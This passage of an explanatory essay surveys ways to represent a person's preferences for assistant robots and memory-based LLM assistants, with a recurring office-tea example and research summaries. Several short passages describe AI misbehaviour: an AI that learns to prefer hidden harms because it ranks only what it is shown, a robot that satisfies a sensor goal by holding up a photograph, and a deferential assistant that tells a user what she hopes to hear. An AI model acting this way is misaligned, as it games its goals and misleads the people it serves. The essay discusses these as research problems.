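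Von Wright built this reading into his logic as a principle called amplification. If *p* is better than *q*, and *r* is some fact that the comparison doesn't mention, then *p* is better than *q* when *r* is true in both cases and when it is false in both cases:

(*p* > *q*) ↔ ((*p* ∧ *r*) > (*q* ∧ *r*)) ∧ ((*p* ∧ ¬*r*) > (*q* ∧ ¬*r*)).

The summer statement doesn't mention cake, so amplification lets the robot add cake to both sides:

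(cold ∧ summer ∧ cake) > (hot ∧ summer ∧ cake).

The cake statement doesn't mention summer, so the robot can add that too:

(hot ∧ summer ∧ cake) > (cold ∧ summer ∧ cake).

Another of von Wright's principles, asymmetry, is that someone who prefers one thing to another can't also prefer the second to the first. By this principle, the two statements contradict each other. That can't be right, because the woman could mention both preferences in one conversation without anybody thinking she had contradicted herself.

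She probably meant something looser. *Preference Logic* concentrates on the strict reading, but *Everything else being equal* (2009) distinguishes "all other things being equal" from "all other things being normal". The second reading allows for defeaters, which are circumstances that cancel a preference. She would then prefer cold drinks on a normal summer day, and a day with cake might not count as normal. This removes the contradiction, but the robot still doesn't know what to bring until someone tells it whether the cake defeats her preference for cold drinks or the heat defeats her preference for hot ones.

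### A table with a conflict and a gap

Boutilier and colleagues designed CP-nets, or conditional preference networks, to store preferences that depend on circumstances. The user lists the features of an outcome and, for each feature, identifies any others, called its parents, that can change her preference about it. Each feature has a table that ranks its values, everything else being equal, for every combination of its parents' values.

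The temperature of the woman's drink has two parents, the weather and the cake. The robot takes both as given, since it can't change the weather and the cake is already on the desk. The two statements fill in the table like this:

| Summer day | Cake | Ranking of drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Cold over hot |
| No | Yes | Hot over cold |
| Yes | Yes | Cold over hot, and hot over cold |
| No | No | None |

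A CP-net must have exactly one ranking in each row, so this table doesn't qualify. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) studies a looser version, the generalised CP-net, in which rows may conflict or be missing. An improving flip changes one feature to a better value, according to some row, and leaves the other features unchanged. One outcome beats another if a series of improving flips turns the second into the first.

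On the July afternoon, flipping from hot tea to iced tea is an improvement according to the summer statement, and flipping back is an improvement according to the cake statement. Together, the statements imply that hot tea is better than itself. Goldsmith and colleagues call a network inconsistent if any outcome is better than itself, and they prove that a single conflicting row is enough to cause this.

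The harm this does depends on how the robot answers queries. If it follows flips, it goes wrong only about summer days with cake, because no flip changes the weather or the cake. Boutilier and colleagues define a network's conclusions as whatever is true in every ranking that fits all its rows. This works well for the complete tables they mainly had in mind, but no ranking fits the conflicting row, so every conclusion is trivially true, including that she prefers iced tea in January.

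The missing row does less harm. Boutilier and colleagues expect users to leave some rows out, and their procedure for finding the best outcome still works. It goes through the features, parents before children, and assigns each the best value given those already set. At a missing row it keeps every value that no other value beats, so on a cool day without cake it returns both hot tea and iced tea. It also returns both if she is indifferent, but in the network indifference allows flips in both directions, while a missing row allows none. The robot can bring whichever drink is closer if she has said she doesn't mind, but it has a reason to ask if she has said nothing.

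Suppose the robot asks about July and she says she always wants hot tea with cake. The designer can then replace the conflicting entries with "hot over cold", and the network gives the right answer. But the network will also treat some other reasonable statements as contradictions. Suppose she doesn't care whether her cup is red or blue, but likes the saucer to match. Under the everything-else-equal reading, not caring about the cup means that a blue cup on a red saucer is as good as a red cup on a red saucer, which she would deny. If the designer makes the cup a parent of the saucer, a blue cup on a blue saucer is again better than itself. The designer can fix this by treating cup and saucer as one feature with four possible values.

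CP-nets can't settle most trade-offs. If a person prefers hot tea to cold and green tea to black, the network ranks hot green tea first and cold black tea last. If the kitchen has only hot black tea and cold green tea, the network ranks neither above the other, because it has no record of which feature matters more to the person. A utility function would rank them, but its numbers may be arbitrary.

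Finding the best outcome is fast, since the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of features. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes can require searching through long series of flips. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete for general networks, so computer scientists don't expect any program to solve it quickly in every case. This matters little for one woman's tea, but it might matter for a robot that stores a whole household's preferences about meals, lights and music.

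### What people typically want

With the formats above, somebody has to enter every statement. Commonsense knowledge graphs come already filled in, but their statements describe people in general. Each statement links two phrases by a named relation. ConceptNet, one of the best-known graphs, grew out of a project that collected everyday knowledge from volunteers. Its Desires relation links a conscious being to something it typically wants. CausesDesire links a circumstance to something it makes people want, and MotivatedByGoal links an action to people's reason for doing it.

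ATOMIC is a graph about events, which researchers built by asking crowdworkers what usually comes before and after each event. For an event such as "PersonX drinks tea", it has separate relations for why PersonX did it, what PersonX needed to do beforehand, what PersonX will want next and what other people will want next. "Needed" here means a precondition, such as boiling water, not something whose absence would harm PersonX.

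In ConceptNet, the woman's two statements might become "hot day CausesDesire cold drink" and "eating cake CausesDesire hot drink". (Both entries are invented.) These entries leave out that the statements are about her. They also leave out that she was comparing two options, because each entry names what people want but not what they would give up for it. A query about a hot day with cake would return both drinks. People can want both at once, so the entries don't contradict each other, but they don't help the robot choose. ConceptNet weights each entry by how well the sources support it, not by how much anybody wants the drink.

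Such entries can still serve as defaults for people the robot has just met. In the studies of digital twins, the average person's answer was hard to improve on as a prediction. A robot that knows nothing else about a visitor could reasonably offer a cold drink in July.

*A Knowledge Driven Approach to Adaptive Assistance Using Preference Reasoning and Explanation* (Wilson, Gilpin and Rabkina, 2020) describes a design for a robot that uses general knowledge and personal preferences to help people sort pills into a weekly box. Facts such as "Wednesday is a weekday" come from ConceptNet. The user's preferences are stored as separate entries that begin with "prefers user". In the paper's example, the user has to take the drug levodopa before physical activity, and she has physical therapy at one o'clock on Wednesday. The robot suggests the morning compartment if she prefers to take the pill a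 few hours ahead, or the afternoon compartment if she prefers to take it just before the activity.

When the user asks why, the program lists the steps of its reasoning and labels each with its source, such as ConceptNet, her calendar or a preference she stated. She can then see which entry to correct, which is a big advantage over a table of bare numbers. Wilson and colleagues worked through one scenario to demonstrate the parts of the system, which they had not yet fully connected. They assumed that the user would state her preferences herself.

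### Why an option isn't a cup of tea

Abdel-Keream and colleagues, at the University of Bremen, developed a format for robots in which an entry can describe the whole situation. The format is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and their relations that a program can reason with. They extended SOMA, an existing ontology of everyday activities for robots, and wrote their additions in OWL, a standard language for ontologies.

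They begin with the question "Would you like coffee or tea?" The options are two situations, one in which the listener drinks coffee and one in which she drinks tea. They can't be two existing cups if nobody has made either drink, and they aren't two hypothetical cups, because the question also implies that the speaker will make the drink and hand it over, and that the listener will drink it. A system that recommends products can get by with ranking objects, but the researchers argue that a robot can't, because its actions bring about whole situations. Each situation can include people, objects, actions and times, so drinking iced tea in July and drinking it in January can be different options.

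They define decision-making as a mental task in which someone chooses from a set of options that describe hypothetical worlds. A preference is a person's disposition towards certain choices in such decisions. The woman can prefer tea to coffee while she is asleep, just as a cup can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

The robot stores a description of this disposition as a preference order, which is a partial order of descriptions of situations. "Partial" means that it can leave some pairs unranked. The order ranks descriptions rather than single situations because a preference for tea over coffee applies to many afternoons. The same description can appear in several orders, so "she has a hot drink" could be at the top of one and at the bottom of another. The researchers don't assume that people choose rationally, and they cite evidence that human preferences can be circular. A partial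 order can't be circular, so the robot would have to leave out part of such a person's preferences.

The researchers add in a footnote that the situations must be similar except for the difference that defines the choice. Otherwise, the robot might infer from someone's preference for coffee over tea that she would rather drink coffee in agony than tea while feeling splendid. Hansson needed the same everything-else-equal condition for his table. None of the three formal definitions includes this condition.

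The ontology has to support answers to four questions:

1. What preferences does the user have that relate to this situation, such as her ranking of breakfast dishes?
2. Which of the available options would she prefer?
3. Which preferences can the robot satisfy? It may have no sugar, for example, but be able to offer another sweetener.
4. Can the robot infer a preference from other preferences? Someone who prefers an effect might therefore prefer its cause.

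The inference in the fourth question is risky because a woman who would prefer to be more awake at nine in the evening may still not want the coffee that would wake her.

The query for the second question finds a preference of the user's and a situation that fits a description in that preference's order, provided no other entry ranks above that description. Suppose one order ranks cold drinks above hot ones on summer days, and another ranks hot drinks above cold ones with cake. On the July afternoon, drinking iced tea fits the top description in the summer order and drinking hot tea fits the top description in the cake order, so the query would return both. The ontology can express the exception if somebody adds it, but its definitions include no rule for deciding between two orders.

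Abdel-Keream and colleagues tested the ontology by running queries over example data. On a desktop computer, a reasoning program took about 66 milliseconds to organise the ontology and about one millisecond to answer each query. The researchers printed the queries for the first two questions but omitted the queries and rules for the other two to save space. The test shows that the ontology can express such questions and that a program can answer them quickly. It involved no robot or real user, and the researchers took the preferences as known in advance, so it can't show whether people's preferences fit this format or how well the ontology handles conflicting preferences.

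### Tea and coffee at once

Abdel-Keream and colleagues point out a further difficulty. Many databases treat anything they don't contain as false, so if a café's order list shows no coffee for table four, table four hasn't ordered coffee. OWL instead makes the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement may be true or false. This suits a robot that knows very little about the people around it.

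Options can cause trouble in an ontology, though. The ontology might have one description for situations in which the woman drinks tea and another for situations in which she drinks coffee. A person would see these as alternatives, but unless somebody has entered that no situation fits both, the program can't rule out a situation in which she drinks tea and coffee together. It might even conclude that she would prefer to have both.

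The designer can state that the two descriptions exclude each other. But a general rule that nobody has two drinks at once would be wrong about people who like water with their coffee. Checking each pair of drinks would be tedious, since 20 drinks make 190 pairs. The researchers suggest looking at non-monotonic reasoning, in which a program draws a conclusion by default and withdraws it if new information counts against it. The robot could then assume that she wants one drink until it learns otherwise.

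The older formats avoid this problem. In a CP-net, the drink can be a single feature, which has only one value at a time. Von Wright took a preference for tea over coffee to mean that tea without coffee is better than coffee without tea, so the statement doesn't rank having both.

### Adding weights to conflicting statements

The CP-net and the Bremen ontology both need someone to settle the conflict between summer and cake. Armstrong, who argued that a robot can't learn what people want from behaviour alone, has also proposed a method for combining conflicting preferences automatically. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes within a limited mental picture, with everything else staying the same. Each is weighted by its strength, which is averaged over several ways of asking the question.

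Armstrong illustrates this with an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. It prefers a cube in the right bin to a cube in the wrong bin with weight 20. It prefers the right bin to the floor with weight 12, and the floor to the wrong bin with weight 12. These don't add up, since two steps of 12 make 24. The method looks for the utilities that fit best, giving heavier preferences more influence. It minimises

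Σ *w* × (utility gap − *w*)²,

where *w* is the weight of each preference and the utility gap is how much better the preferred option is. The right bin ends up 10.46 better than the floor, which is a compromise between the 10 that the first comparison implies and the 12 of the others.

Suppose the woman prefers iced tea on summer days with weight 4 and hot tea with cake with weight 6. (The weights are invented.) If *d* is how much better iced tea is than hot tea in July with cake, the method minimises

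4(*d* − 4)² + 6(*d* + 6)².

The minimum is at *d* = −2, so the robot brings hot tea. The method can also use meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's preferences. If she says she doesn't like choosing her drinks based on the weather, the robot might cut the summer weight to 2. Hot tea would then be ahead by 4.

This turns her two statements into a decision without anyone adding an exception, just as adding up scores in a utility function would. But it works only if the weights reflect how much each preference matters to her. One reader of Armstrong's example noted that people have trouble using a scale consistently when some things matter to them far more than others, and may not notice the inconsistency. Their answers may also change with how the question is worded.

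The method also produces strange results when no comparison connects two groups of outcomes. The imaginary robot has no preference between an egg on its conveyor belt and an egg anywhere else, so the method gives both groups the same average value. As a result, some positions on the belt get a positive score that the robot's preferences don't justify. Similarly, if nobody had asked the woman to compare drinks with snacks, the robot would give her drinks and her snacks the same average value.

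Armstrong then puts purple cubes and purple eggs on the belt. A purple cube is more like a red cube than like a blue egg, but the robot's preferences don't determine whether the robot should treat it as a red cube, treat it partly as one, or ignore it. The woman's records have the same problem with a cup of lukewarm tea, which is neither clearly hot nor clearly cold.

### What the words refer to

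Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that such difficulties go much deeper than borderline cases. People mostly care about things they infer rather than sense directly. Suppose the woman prefers tea from farms that treat their pickers well. She will never meet the pickers and has only the label to go on, but she wants the farms to treat them well, not merely to believe that they do. A robot that learned her preference from how she reacted to packets of tea might buy whichever had the most reassuring label. In Wentworth's own example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Since she notices a genocide only if it appears in the pictures, the AI may learn that she prefers unreported genocides to reported ones.

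The robot can't always go by the facts instead of the woman's beliefs, because some of the things she cares about may not exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. In the office, the woman might ask for a tea that "draws out toxins". If no tea does this, her preference record doesn't refer to any tea in the shop. A robot that adopts her picture of the world will make bad predictions, but in a more accurate picture her words may have no meaning. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the things in a person's picture of it, and what it means for them to correspond.

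The same problem can arise when a robot improves its own model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that has to keep a room at a certain temperature and represents temperature as the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms as distinct objects, in which case its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

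De Blanc considers defining goals by sensor readings, which stay the same when the theory changes, but rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for what people care about. A robot whose goal was to see a steaming cup on the desk could achieve it by holding a photograph of one up to its camera. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also aims to prevent such self-deception. It proposes that designers describe the objects they care about and let the machine find whatever matches the description in the model it has learned. For tea, the description might cover the leaves, the water and the temperature. This works only if the designers' assumptions about the world are good enough for the description to pick out the right things.

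De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one. The translation gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old state. A new state's utility is the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. To find a good translation, a program also constructs one in the opposite direction and adjusts both until each model can be used in place of the other. The program translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's prediction, and the two models' predictions of what the sensors will detect should also agree.

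De Blanc tested this on a machine whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The machine starts with a model of the corridor that has four squares, then switches to one that has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and the other squares stayed at 0. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

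An even split could give lukewarm tea far too high a utility. Suppose the robot's old model contains only hot and cold drinks and the new one adds lukewarm drinks. The woman likes hot tea and iced tea equally, so each has a utility of 1. If the translation treats lukewarm tea as half hot and half cold, its utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, even though she would probably dislike it. The translation reflects how drinks behave, such as how they cool, but not how they taste to her.

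Wentworth is more hopeful about ordinary things than about ghosts. Trees form a pattern that even an alien could recognise, because examining one tree helps to predict others. "Tea" probably refers to such a pattern too, so a robot and a person with very different pictures of the world could still mean the same thing by it. But this doesn't tell the robot what to do when a word refers to nothing.

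A reply to Wentworth's post argues that designers shouldn't impose a general rule for such cases, because people have their own preferences about how to handle them. People often find out that something they valued doesn't exist, and they revise what they want. The reply suggests that an AI should learn which ways of revising people would endorse on reflection. A robot that couldn't find a tea that draws out toxins would then tell the woman so and ask what she had hoped the tea would do for her. If she says she just wanted something without caffeine, the robot can store that.

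## What happens when assistants keep preferences as notes?

A robot could store the woman's wish for something without caffeine as a sentence, much as she said it. Many assistants built on language models keep preferences this way. A model picks out sentences worth keeping from a conversation or a video and saves each as a preference record. If a new sentence conflicts with an old one, the model updates the old record. When the user needs something, a search program retrieves the records that seem related and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model decides what to do with them.

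With notes, nobody has to list the features of a drink in advance, and the assistant can store the woman's statements about summer and cake as they are. But the rules for extracting, updating and using notes are mostly instructions to a language model, which may misapply them.

### What goes into a record

Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, describe an assistant that helps people book cinema tickets. It runs on GPT-5.4 and takes the user through six stages, from choosing a film to confirming the booking. Each record has a description in plain language, a strength and a list of the stages where it applies. A preference is hard if the user accepts only options that satisfy it, and soft if she would also accept alternatives. Unclear cases count as soft. A version for the office might hold these records:

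| Description | Strength | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no caffeine after four o'clock | Hard | Choosing the drink |
| Prefers green tea to black | Soft | Choosing the drink |
| Keeps cups away from her laptop | Hard | Putting the cup down |

At half past four, an assistant following MAESTRO's rules would apply the hard preference first, ruling out green and black tea. If only peppermint and rooibos remain, neither of which satisfies the soft preference, it would suggest whichever seems closer to green tea. It may use a soft preference to recommend an option, but it doesn't hide the others.

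The time limit in the first record appears only in the description, because the format has no separate field for it. Lee and colleagues instruct the extracting model to keep such qualifiers, since dropping one makes a conditional preference unconditional. If the model shortened the record to "takes no caffeine", the woman would stop getting green tea in the mornings too.

The model also has to decide whether a remark expresses a preference worth keeping. If the robot offers green or black tea and she says "green", MAESTRO's instructions treat this as a choice made to move things along, so the model should store nothing. If she mentions unprompted that she likes green tea, the model should store that. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests models on preferences that users state outright, mention in passing, show through their style or express as feedback on an experience. Feedback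 such as "That last one was bitter" might mean that she dislikes sencha or that the tea was steeped too long.

Updates can go wrong even when the model has interpreted every remark correctly. In MAESTRO, a soft preference becomes hard if the user repeats it without a word such as "ideally". This is reasonable in a seven-minute booking, but the woman might say "ideally green" on Monday and only "green tea" on Thursday because she is busy. The robot would then treat every other drink as unacceptable. It could also mistake her statement about hot drinks with cake for a correction of her statement about summer, and overwrite the one about summer.

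Unlike a plain list of sentences, MAESTRO's format links each filter and each failed search to the record that caused it. If a user stops insisting on an IMAX screen, the program clears the IMAX filter and reconsiders the cinemas it had ruled out because of it.

Lee and colleagues had 33 students book tickets with MAESTRO and with an ordinary chatbot, both by text and by voice. The chatbot's final bookings missed an average of 0.61 hard preferences by text and 0.42 by voice, while MAESTRO's missed 0.27 in both. With MAESTRO, 76% of bookings were fully correct in both modes, compared with 61% by text and 67% by voice for the chatbot, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

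The chatbot had the whole conversation in its prompt, while MAESTRO had only its notes and the most recent turns, so replacing most of a conversation with notes did no obvious harm. But the notes may not explain the improvement, because MAESTRO also had a different screen layout and could filter and sort the options. The researchers didn't measure how accurate the notes were. They also scripted the students' preferences, so the study can't show how well MAESTRO updates its notes when someone changes her mind.

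### Five days at one desk

The woman with the empty cup hasn't said anything, so an assistant that learns only from her remarks would have nothing to record. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) built a robot that writes its notes from video. They filmed one person doing the same morning routine at a desk on five days. The person sat down with an empty bowl, poured cereal and milk, ate, worked on a laptop, used a wet wipe and left. The robot could help in six ways, such as bringing the milk or putting the bowl away.

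A flat list of rules would have trouble with the bowl, because the robot should fill an empty bowl with cereal before breakfast but take it away afterwards. Similarly, an empty tea cup might need refilling in mid-afternoon but washing when the woman is packing her bag. The researchers therefore organised the memory by phases of activity. Each phase has its own rules linking what the robot sees to what it should do, and the memory also lists the events that mark a change of phase, such as picking up a spoon.

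A vision-language model reads this memory and recent video frames about once a second, and either names a task or does nothing. At the end of the day, the same model spends about a minute reviewing 200 frames from the day, the old memory and any user feedback. It looks for things the person did without help that the robot could have done, and revises the rules.

On the first day, before it had a memory, the model never recognised when to bring milk. It recognised 87% of these moments on the second day, but only 69% by the fifth. A version without memory stayed at or near zero throughout, because a bowl of cereal doesn't show that this person takes milk with it. Organising the memory by phase helped most with clearing up. By the fifth day, the robot recognised 69% of the moments to put the bowl away, compared with 7% for a version that kept its memory as a flat list. The average delay before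 it first proposed the right task fell from about five seconds to one.

The memory also made the robot propose tasks too often. On the fifth day, it proposed a task in about 26% of the moments when it should have done nothing, compared with 15% for the model without memory. It repeatedly made this mistake when the person briefly handled an object without going on to the next step of the routine. The woman who fidgets with her cup would probably cause the same mistake. Lee, Park and colleagues say that asking is often better in such cases, but their robot can't ask.

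Out-of-date notes can be worse than none. In a later test, a person's routine changed from eating cereal to taking vitamins. On the first day of the new routine, the robot with the old memory did worse than one with no memory at all. After one nightly revision, it did about as well as a robot that had started afresh. Without these revisions, it never caught up with the robot that had no memory.

The test was small, with one person following a set sequence for about four minutes a day. The researchers decided which task was right at each second, and the robot made its predictions from recordings, so the person couldn't respond to them. The robot arm also had trouble carrying out some tasks. It delivered the cereal in nine of ten attempts but the milk in only three of ten.

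### Lasting preferences and passing ones

Suppose the woman has a deadline and asks for strong black tea on three afternoons that week. A note that she "prefers strong black tea" would probably be wrong by the following week, while "wants more caffeine under pressure" might hold for years. The robot has to distinguish her lasting preferences from the effects of the deadline.

In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers to try to separate the lasting part of a preference, which they call a persona, from the situation, which they call an episode. Someone at work and someone shopping may both pick the shorter answer because both value efficiency, so a good system should represent them the same way.

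EpiPersona turns each of a person's choices into a vector *w*, a list of numbers that represents a possible reason for the choice. It then replaces *w* with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed-size set of learned vectors *z*₁ to *z*ₙ shared by all users. The nearest entry is the *z*ᵢ with the smallest distance ‖*w* − *z*ᵢ‖. This replacement discards many details of the particular occasion. The person's persona is the set of entries that replaced their vectors.

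One version of EpiPersona predicts a new choice by combining the persona with the new situation, scoring each answer and turning the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If answer A scores 0.4 higher than answer B, the probability that the person prefers A is about 60%. Another version writes a description of what the person would want in this situation, and a separate language model uses it to choose between the answers.

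A judge given the written descriptions made the right choice 59.4% of the time on Prism, a collection of choices by people from 75 countries. With no personal information, the same judge was right 56.3% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. On a second collection, the figures were 66.1% and 64.4%, with margins of error of about four points. None of the people tested had appeared in the training data, which makes the task harder, but the gains are small.

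When a new situation was unlike those in a person's history, EpiPersona's accuracy fell by about 4 points, compared with 14 and 18 points for two methods that summarise people in words. Zhang and colleagues also asked a large language model to adapt a written summary of a person to the situation, but this did no better than the summary alone. Writing "prefers strong black tea" and relying on the model to allow for the deadline may therefore not work very well.

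However, the woman couldn't open the codebook and correct an entry. The method also assumes that the lasting part exists. Better predictions suggest that the division is useful, but they don't show that each person really has a fixed persona.

### Which questions are worth asking now?

Some preferences never show up in what a person says or does near the robot. The robot can ask about them, but every question interrupts the person. Suppose knowing whether she takes milk would improve each cup of tea by 0.05, and asking lowers the total by 0.15. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses these illustrative numbers for an airline seat preference. A robot that considers only the current cup would lose 0.10 by asking, so it never asks, even if it makes her tea for years. Over four cups, the answer adds 0.20, for a net gain of 0.05.

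Wang and colleagues designed a method for web agents, programs that book travel or shop online for someone, that counts these later benefits. The value of learning a preference *m* is

*V*(*m*) = Σ (expected improvement in each future task) − (cost of asking and of disclosing the answer).

The agent estimates how often each kind of task will come up and tries out possible answers to its questions on sample tasks to see how much each would improve its choices. It then asks the questions it expects to help most within a budget and saves the answers in a profile for later tasks.

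They tested the method on 180 invented users, each with 27 attributes, some of them hidden from the agent. Net utility is the total quality of ten tasks minus the costs of asking and disclosure:

| How the agent decides what to ask | Questions per user | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 6.289 |
| Asks everything | 13.5 | 4.918 |
| Counts only the current task | 2.0 | 6.664 |
| Counts later tasks too | 3.7 | 6.755 |
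| Knows the answers and the future | 2.1 | 7.058 |

The gain from counting later tasks was small here and narrowly missed statistical significance. Over 20 tasks, the gain was larger and significant among users who had at least one preference that, like the one about milk, was worth learning only because the agent would use it repeatedly. Such preferences made up about a third of the missing preferences that were worth learning and within the budget. The agent that counted only the current task learned 5% of these repeated-use preferences, and the new method learned 80%.

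The agent with perfect foresight learned only 45% of the preferences, so the new method asks more questions than it needs to. That agent also never needed to ask about one of these preferences before the first task that used it. A robot that did the same could wait until its user wants a cup of tea before asking about milk, then ask even though that cup alone wouldn't justify the question.

The agent got practically the same results whether it predicted the user's future tasks in detail or assumed that every kind of task was equally likely. These findings all depend on how heavily Wang and colleagues penalized questions, and on simulated users who answer clearly and never change their minds. They acknowledge that real people may answer unclearly and change their minds.

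### Finding the right note months later

After a year, the robot might have thousands of records, too many to put in every prompt. A common solution is to turn each record and the current request into vectors, which lie close together when the texts are about similar things, and retrieve the records closest to the request. The sample prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) include the 20 records most similar to the request.

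The notes most similar to a search query aren't necessarily the most relevant. A search for "she has finished her tea" would easily find "prefers green tea to black" but might miss "has trouble sleeping after late meetings", which matters more at half past four. And a program that always retrieves 20 records will do so even if none of them is relevant to the request.

Several benchmarks test whether models follow preferences from long histories. PrefEval has 3,000 preferences on 20 everyday topics (*Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, 2026). The user reveals a preference, and a related question comes up after some unrelated conversation (*Learning What to Share and What to Personalize*, 2026). When PrefEval came out in 2025, models with no special help followed the preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns. In PersonaMem, another 2025 benchmark,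 the user's profile changes over time, and leading models recognised the changes only about half the time. Both results are for older models.

Newer tests make preferences harder to spot. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), users never state them directly. Models identified 48.9% of preferences that fit a common stereotype, 41.6% of neutral ones and 33.0% of those that went against a stereotype. The models apparently relied on what people in the user's group usually like, much as the digital twins did.

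Cutting the conversation history to a quarter of its length by removing irrelevant parts didn't noticeably improve the scores. The models' main difficulty was therefore interpreting the hints, which a better search program wouldn't solve.

*HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models notice that a preference has changed. Each simulated user has six months of conversation, during which she mentions events in her life without saying how they affected her preferences. The researchers based the frequency and size of the changes on 83,024 ratings they collected from 160 real people over 13 weeks. The best of 25 leading models scored 52.8%. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers.

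A robot might have a note that a woman likes strong coffee at three, and later hear her mention that her doctor is worried about her heart. The two statements don't contradict each other, so a model that looks for conflicting statements would leave the note unchanged. Even if the robot retrieved both statements, it could still bring her the coffee.

### Using a note in the wrong place

A robot that follows its notes more faithfully isn't always more helpful. If the woman asks for tea for six visitors, the robot shouldn't make all six cups the way she likes hers. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement in messages to third parties, where social or institutional norms may make a user's preference inappropriate. For example, someone who likes jokes in her own chats may not want them in a letter to the tax office.

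Yoon and colleagues measured how often models applied preferences where they belonged and how often they misapplied them. Models that followed preferences more closely also misapplied them more. Neither stronger reasoning nor instructions to be selective fully solved the problem. The researchers conclude that models treat preferences as rules that hold everywhere. A model that applies preferences where they don't belong could therefore score higher on a test like PrefEval, which rewards following them.

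*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) also found widespread over-personalisation, in a test built on more than 8,000 preferences. *OP-Bench* (2026) traces the problem to a search program that retrieves records even when they are completely irrelevant, and a model that then gives them too much weight. Memory also made the models' answers more deferential, and more alike across related questions. If a record shows that the woman loves coffee and she asks whether a fourth cup will keep her awake, a deferential assistant may say it won't because that is what she hopes to hear.

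An assistant can become tiresome by bringing up a preference too often, even if its record is correct. One test in the *PersonaMem-v3* benchmark (2026) uses a series of questions that each invite a mention of the same preference, to see whether the assistant keeps bringing it up. A robot that serves sencha every day because she once praised it would fail this test, and would also prevent her from discovering that she likes oolong. Other tests involve sensitive information that the assistant shouldn't mention in front of other people, and preferences the user has told it to stop using.

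The difference depends partly on the instructions that designers give the model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, one sample prompt directs the model to use a memory if it is clearly relevant and not to force the others in. Another directs it always to look for connections and to leave out a memory only if it is unrelated and would mislead. With the same records, a robot given the first prompt might fetch a glass of water without comment, while one given the second might bring up her taste for sencha. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether a model can tell for itself when to use a memory, by keeping the memory the same and changing the situation.

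Some assistants, such as ChatGPT with its Memory feature, keep records from one session to the next, so a mistake can affect conversations months later. Users have some protection if they can find and remove a bad record. Wang and colleagues recommend that users be able to see, edit and delete what an agent has learned, and that agents ask questions only with consent. Records are easiest to review and correct when they are written as sentences. Zhang and colleagues warn that learned personas may encode health conditions or political beliefs that the person never disclosed. A user can't easily find these in a persona stored as a list of numbers.

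### Sentences or formal records?

Sentences can record almost anything the woman might say. The robot can quickly store "Don't use the blue mug, it was my father's" as a note. With a CP-net, somebody would first have to make the mug a feature and list its possible values, and the network still couldn't record the reason. The reason matters if the robot later has to decide whether it may wash or move the mug.

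Formal records reveal conflicts better than notes do. In a CP-net, a program can detect the clash between summer and cake and alert the designer. If the two statements are stored as notes, there is no such warning. On the July afternoon, the robot would probably retrieve both, and the model would choose a drink. It may choose sensibly, because it has learned a lot about how people eat cake. But nothing guarantees that it would make the same choice the next day, or if the notes were in a different order.

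The woman can read a note and see that it is wrong, which she probably couldn't do with a set of OWL definitions. But she can't tell from the note what the robot will do, since that also depends on which other notes the program retrieves and how the designer worded the prompt. With a formal record, an engineer can work out the answer to every query in advance, provided the record is correct.

A designer can combine the two by keeping most preferences as sentences and storing the few strict ones in a form that ordinary code can enforce. MAESTRO partly does this with its hard and soft labels, but a language model still assigns the labels and decides when to apply a filter. For "no caffeine after four", the robot could store the time and the ingredient as separate fields. A few lines of code would then remove the Assam and the sencha from the list before the model chose a drink.

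## Do people have preferences waiting to be looked up?

A preference record can be correct only if the woman has a preference for it to match. On the simplest view, her preferences are stored facts about her, like her date of birth. Even if she has never told anyone that she prefers sencha to Assam, the preference already exists, and a question or a choice only reveals it. Standard economics assumes something close to this, but many psychologists think that people often construct their preferences while they choose or answer.

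Researchers can test the simple view. The woman gives the same date of birth whether she writes it on a form or says it aloud, whatever she was thinking about just before, and whatever other dates are on the list. If she stores her preferences in the same way, they should not depend on these things either.

### Choosing one bet and charging more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students about pairs of imaginary bets like this one:

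| | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | $4 (99% chance) | $1 (1% chance) | $3.95 |
| Long shot | $16 (33% chance) | $2 (67% chance) | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should set a higher price for it than for the other bet.

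Across six pairs of bets, the students picked the safer bet 51% of the time, and in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this every time they picked the safer bet. Carelessness would have produced mistakes in both directions, but when students picked the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 6% of the time. The students weren't indifferent either, since they rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, and no lower when they reversed themselves.

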